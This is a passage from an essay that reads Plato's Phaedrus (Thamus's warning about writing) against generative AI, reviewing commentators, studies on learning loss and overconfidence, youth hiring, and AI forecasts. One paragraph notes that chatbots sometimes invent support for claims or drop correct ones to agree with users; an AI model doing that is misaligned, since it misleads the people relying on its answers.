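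Jacobs goes further than Ess and says that Plato made no argument about writing and gave no warning about it, or he would not have written dialogues for people to read. That claim is too strong, because Thamus gives reasons, Phaedrus accepts them and Socrates adds his own. Plato could also write dialogues and still warn people about relying on writing. Ess does not offer his reading as reassurance about AI. In a forecast for 2035, he expects AI to deprive people of chances to acquire and practise the virtues they need as citizens.

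Zaretsky, who teaches at the University of Houston, answers Tufekci by drawing on the rest of the dialogue. Socrates and Phaedrus talk without a script, and they see the subject differently with each turn in the conversation. Zaretsky takes this as Plato's main point. He cites the historian Pierre Hadot, who held that Plato's Academy meant to form its students and not merely inform them. Zaretsky hopes that ChatGPT might push universities back towards conversation, though he concedes that expanding the ancient model will not rescue them. He says the college essay died years ago, because few of his students can write a clear thesis or want to learn how.

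He also says Plato believed that reading could not change a person's perspective in this way, which is doubtful. Elay Shech, a philosopher at Auburn University who writes for the Templeton Foundation, agrees with his former teacher David Roochnik that Plato wrote dialogues to overcome the limits of writing. On this view, Socrates sometimes gives mediocre arguments on purpose. Some readers are satisfied and move on, while others object and so begin their own conversation with Plato.

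### Can a chatbot answer back?

Socrates complained that a text repeats itself when someone questions it, addresses every reader alike and needs its author to defend it. Appiah says that language models can answer questions and adjust to the person asking, which Socrates found writing unable to do. Shech opens his essay with the king's warning and agrees that these systems could erode the skills they imitate, but he also thinks questioning one is much more like a Platonic dialogue than reading a book is. Kuhn had already argued in 2012 that Plato would probably accept texts as teachers if they could converse.

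So the complaint about repetition no longer applies, and the one about audience applies only in part. A chatbot can explain the same idea differently to a child and a physicist, although it usually has no information about them beyond what they type.

The complaint that a text cannot defend itself is harder to settle. A chatbot can defend a passage at any length, but this is useful only if it defends true claims and gives up false ones. A model fails at this when it invents support for a claim or abandons a correct one to agree with the user. The Baffler treats these as faults that companies are gradually fixing. Socrates also expected the author to defend the text, and a chatbot's answer has no author who meant something by it.

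In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel follows the French critic Roland Barthes in arguing that readers make the meaning of a text, so a machine's text can mean as much as anyone else's. He is replying to critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who says that language models produce words without any access to the things the words refer to. Gunkel thinks these critics have inherited "logocentrism", a tradition in which words stand for things, speech expresses thought directly, and writing is a second-hand copy that means whatever its author intended. He places Socrates' remark that written words only seem intelligent in the same tradition.

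Gunkel is right that readers can find meaning in words that nobody meant. But Bender's criticism does not depend on ranking speech above writing, because it would apply equally to a machine that spoke. Gunkel's theory also makes Thamus's complaint about readers without instruction more serious. If the meaning of an answer depends on the reader, a reader who knows little about the subject will get less from it and may not realize this.

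A chatbot also differs from a Platonic dialogue in who asks the questions. Socrates asks most of them, and the other person discovers that he did not know what he thought he knew. Appiah remembers telling his biochemistry tutor at Cambridge that he "sort of" understood, and the tutor pressing him until they were both sure he did. People who use a chatbot normally ask the questions, so their beliefs may go untested. Shech therefore tells his students to have the model challenge their views, and The Baffler describes a program called Socratic Mind that answers students' work with further questions. Used this way, a chatbot could reduce the conceit of wisdom. But the user or the designer has to set it up that way, and a more responsive machine also gives people more reason to stop doing the work themselves.

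### The king as regulator

Cordasco wrote partly in response to the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had criticized the University of Chicago's announcement as cynical branding. Schliesser (2026) replied in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)* by going back to the *Phaedrus*. He says readers usually hurry past the start of the story to reach the part about memory. In that opening, Thamus decides whether Theuth's inventions will circulate, and how far. He listens to Theuth about their uses but trusts his own judgment about their harms.

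Schliesser then finds two harms to society as a whole in the king's speech. The first is that writing makes bureaucracy possible, and officials can mistake written reports for the facts and, for example, leave a road unrepaired for too long. He sees a similar danger in language models, because users cannot easily tell how they work or when they are wrong. The second harm is overconfidence. Even if people accomplish more with a new technology, they boast about it and ignore the problems it causes, which makes a community less stable.

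Plato's text supports the second of these better, since in Fowler's translation Thamus says that such people will be hard to get along with. The first is largely Schliesser's own. Theuth was the patron of scribes, but Thamus talks about pupils and never mentions officials. Plato also does not say that Thamus forbade anything.

Postman treats Thamus as a critic. He accepts that a culture may bar a technology, but most of his advice is for people who must understand one that has already arrived. Schliesser is interested in who should have the power to admit a technology. Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, criticizes Postman on similar grounds. He says Postman treats technology as an almost irresistible force, which leaves people with little to do except examine their consciences, when they should be setting limits together through politics. Horning puts Plato in the same line of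 critics as Postman, but on Schliesser's reading the story is about setting limits, although a king sets them without consulting his subjects.

Schliesser admits that actual rulers lack Ammon's insight. They may not foresee the harms, and a technology may change the values by which people later judge it. The Chicago case raises another difficulty, which is that taking the decision away from the inventor achieves little if the person who makes it is just as enthusiastic. Anthropic made Claude, but the university's president, Paul Alivisatos, decided whether the university would adopt it, so he was in the king's position. Schliesser complains that Alivisatos nevertheless sounds like Theuth, repeating the word "tool" and never mentioning risks. Schliesser concedes that the president is also setting up an elaborate system for governing AI, and Alivisatos did tell students that they would learn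 to think without the machines as well as with them.

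## What the evidence says about skill, false confidence and who gains

Researchers can partly check Alivisatos's promise to his students by giving people a language model, taking it away and measuring what they can do alone. Several teams have done this, and their results bear on Thamus's charges about memory and false wisdom. Answering Postman's question about winners and losers requires labour-market data. Forecasting records offer an indirect test of Thamus's remark that inventors judge their own inventions badly.

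### Memory and skill

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what Thamus said about memory. The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly students, from universities around Boston. Eighteen wrote essays with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no help, for 20 minutes in each of three sessions. After the first session, 15 of the ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from their own essay, against two people in each of the other groups. None of the ChatGPT users quoted one correctly. Sensors on the scalp recorded weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group.

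This is weaker evidence for Thamus than it looks. People who paste in a machine's sentences never had them in memory, so they cannot have forgotten them. By the third session, only six of the 18 still failed to quote correctly, perhaps because they had learned to expect the question. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants. They add that weaker connectivity may reflect low motivation, and that reciting a sentence is not the same as understanding an argument. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the people without help, so using an outside aid did not by itself impair quoting. In a fourth session, former ChatGPT users had to write unaided, which could have revealed a lasting effect. But only 18 people took part in that session, and Stanković and colleagues found that the original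 paper contradicts itself about which group quoted better.

Stronger evidence comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, teachers reviewed a topic, then pupils practised it and sat an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only books and notes. Others had a plain chat program built on GPT-4, or a version that held the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers. The plain program raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain program scored 17% lower than those without AI, a difference of about five points out of 100. Pupils who had received hints did about as well as those without AI.

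Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the plain program as a crutch. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT-4 gave the right answer only about half the time. But its reasoning errors hurt practice scores far more than exam scores, so the main problem seems to be that pupils skipped the work. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which makes skipping the work more tempting.

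Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

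How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost the same as the programmers without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

The largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding errors in code. This result counts against Cordasco's argument that students can learn to judge work they could not produce. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI got better at finding errors because they encountered more of them and had to fix them. Cordasco could reply that nobody corrected the AI group's judgments, which he says teachers should do. Still, the gap was largest in the skill he says people must keep when AI is unreliable.

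AI can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people working on algebra or statistics hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none, although the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) summarizes a newer trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 students and a supervised test. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations. Students who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access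 to it.

These results support the king's reasoning more than his prediction. People who let a machine do the work usually learned less, as he would expect. But the same model, GPT-4, did no detectable harm when it gave hints, and some students learned more with AI than without it. This fits Postman's view that a technology brings both harm and benefit, but it fits less well with his claim that a technology's structure largely determines how people use it, because a few lines of instructions to the model changed the outcome.

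None of these experiments lasted long enough to test a prediction about a whole people. Most researchers measured ability within hours or days, but Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. According to Fan, those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Nobody knows whether such a gap would widen over years of schooling, or close once people needed the skill. Fan adds that AI companies' records of how people use AI don't measure what those people can do without it.

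FutureEd's *From the Field* covers a longer period and describes students taking mathematics courses on ALEKS, an online learning platform. By late 2025, the time high-school students spent on word problems had fallen by 31%, and college students' time by 27%. They spent about as long as before on graphing problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot. Fan reports, apparently from the same research, that supervised tests showed students retaining less, while unsupervised scores rose. One would expect these results if some students were using AI in place of practice, though other changes in schools since 2022 may have contributed.

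The experiments also concern learning something new rather than deskilling, and the evidence on deskilling comes mostly from older tools. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, say there is little evidence that calculators made people worse at arithmetic. They also cite a review in which people who relied more on satellite navigation knew their surroundings less well, although people with a poor sense of direction also use it more. They think AI resembles navigation more than calculators, because it can take over a whole task. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, cites another review's conclusion that people may lose particular skills but that their basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. If so, Thamus was right that writing would weaken trained feats of memory, such as a bard's, but wrong that it would weaken memory in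 general.

### The conceit of wisdom

Researchers can look for the conceit of wisdom by comparing what people know with what they think they know. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems of the kind used for admission to American law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. The 22 best performers each got 16 right but thought they had got nearly 18, whereas strong performers in unaided tests tend to underrate themselves slightly.

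Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* also reports that most users sent ChatGPT only one message per question, often just the question itself. People who knew more about AI were also more overconfident, so lessons in how the technology works may not cure the problem.

The details suggest a slightly different fault from the one Thamus described. Before they started, participants expected to get about 16 right with ChatGPT's help. Afterwards they thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7, more than they thought they had got with its help. It actually averaged 13.65. They guessed they would have got 11.6 without it, while an earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems unaided averaged 9.45. So they seem to have overrated ChatGPT by about four points and themselves by about two. Most of this overestimate is misplaced trust in a tool, although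 it still leaves people surer of their answers than they should be. Because everyone in the experiment used AI, the results cannot show that AI made them more overconfident.

The Turkish pupils are a closer match for the readers in Plato's story. Those who practised with the plain program did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who got hints thought they had done significantly better than they would have otherwise, but they had not. By contrast, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group learned less and also rated their own learning lower, so they had at least some idea of what they had missed. They were adults with years of programming experience, and may have had a better sense than schoolchildren of what learning a new tool feels like.

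On this evidence, Thamus was partly right. AI can leave some users, though not all, with a false idea of what they have learned.

Thamus also predicted that people would seem wise to others. AI makes this easier because, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out, part of the ability behind a novice's work may lie in the system rather than the novice.

In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, the committee therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes submissions under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and by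 November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The increase does not show that authors understand their work less, but it leaves reviewers less time to check whether they understand it.

The committee does not mention Plato, but its worry is close to the king's, and its remedy resembles Socrates' demand that authors defend their work in discussion. A video only partly meets that demand, because nobody can question it and an author could read out an AI-written script. Live questions would be a better test but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

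### Winners and losers at work

Young workers are an obvious place to look for Postman's losers, because beginners often do routine work a model can take over. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

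Statistics Canada was more sceptical. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. The American and French researchers partly deal with this by comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, but those jobs may differ in other ways, such as how many people employers hired during the pandemic.

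The studies measure different things in different countries, so they do not directly contradict each other. The French result fits Postman's argument best. If employers keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners, the loss falls on people who never get the job, who are easy to overlook because nobody has dismissed them. Hiring fewer beginners could also affect skill, and Fan cites economists who worry that automating entry-level tasks will remove the work that teaches juniors a trade.

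Beginners who do have jobs may benefit from AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which an AI assistant helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more problems on average, and in most such research the least experienced workers gain the most. In Kenya, however, AI advice helped small-business owners who were already doing well and made results worse for those who were not. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, both programs narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but the gap returned when they sat the exam without AI. Whether AI narrows such gaps may therefore depend on whether people always have access to it.

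Education matters as well as age. Fan compared records of how people use Anthropic's models with the schooling that 670 American occupations require. On average, the measure of AI use was 12–13% in occupations that need a degree and under 1% in those that need little preparation. In 1992, Postman doubted that computers had done much for bricklayers and steelworkers, and by this measure AI has not reached many such workers either. They may therefore avoid its harms as well as miss its benefits.

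The studies are consistent with Postman's general claim, since none found that everyone gained or lost alike. But that result is unsurprising, and the claim does not predict which group will lose. The studies also leave out the kind of power that interested Innis. For example, a worker could earn more by using AI while depending on a company that can change the model or raise its price.

### Inventors as judges

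Recent forecasts about AI seem to count against the king's remark about inventors. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI progress. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

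Todd gives some idea of how large the errors were. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

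These predictions are mostly about what the machines will be able to do, and company leaders have advantages in making them. They see unreleased models, know how much computing power they have bought, and can work to make their own forecasts come true. Thamus says Theuth is wrong about what letters will do to the people who use them, but he doesn't dispute that Theuth knows how letters work. Postman's monks and Gutenberg also knew their machines well, but they didn't foresee what merchants and Luther would do with them. Such effects depend on the choices of millions of other people, which no inventor controls. They can also take decades to appear, and people may then disagree about whether they were good.

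Revenue is a partial exception, because it depends on how many people choose to pay. But it measures only demand for the product, not the product's effects on customers' memory, their children's schooling or their jobs. A company leader could forecast sales exactly and still be wrong about those effects. Todd's scores therefore neither confirm nor refute Postman's claim. Testing it would require comparing what AI leaders and outsiders predicted about matters such as learning or employment with what happened.

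The scores are a problem for anyone who wants outsiders to do the judging. Superforecasters are about as close as we have to disinterested judges, and they were among those who most underestimated AI. A judge who expects too little of a technology will probably prepare for the wrong effects. The judge needs to know what is coming as well as the inventor does, but without being attached to the invention, and it may be hard to find one person with both that knowledge and that detachment.

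Inventors are not always blind to harm, either. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did her part of their study in a fellowship programme there, yet they published evidence that assistants like the company's own can stop people learning. The assistant they tested ran on GPT-4o, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, but their warning applies to AI assistance in general. They found this by experiment after such tools were already in wide use, which is easier than foreseeing it, as Thamus asked Theuth to do.
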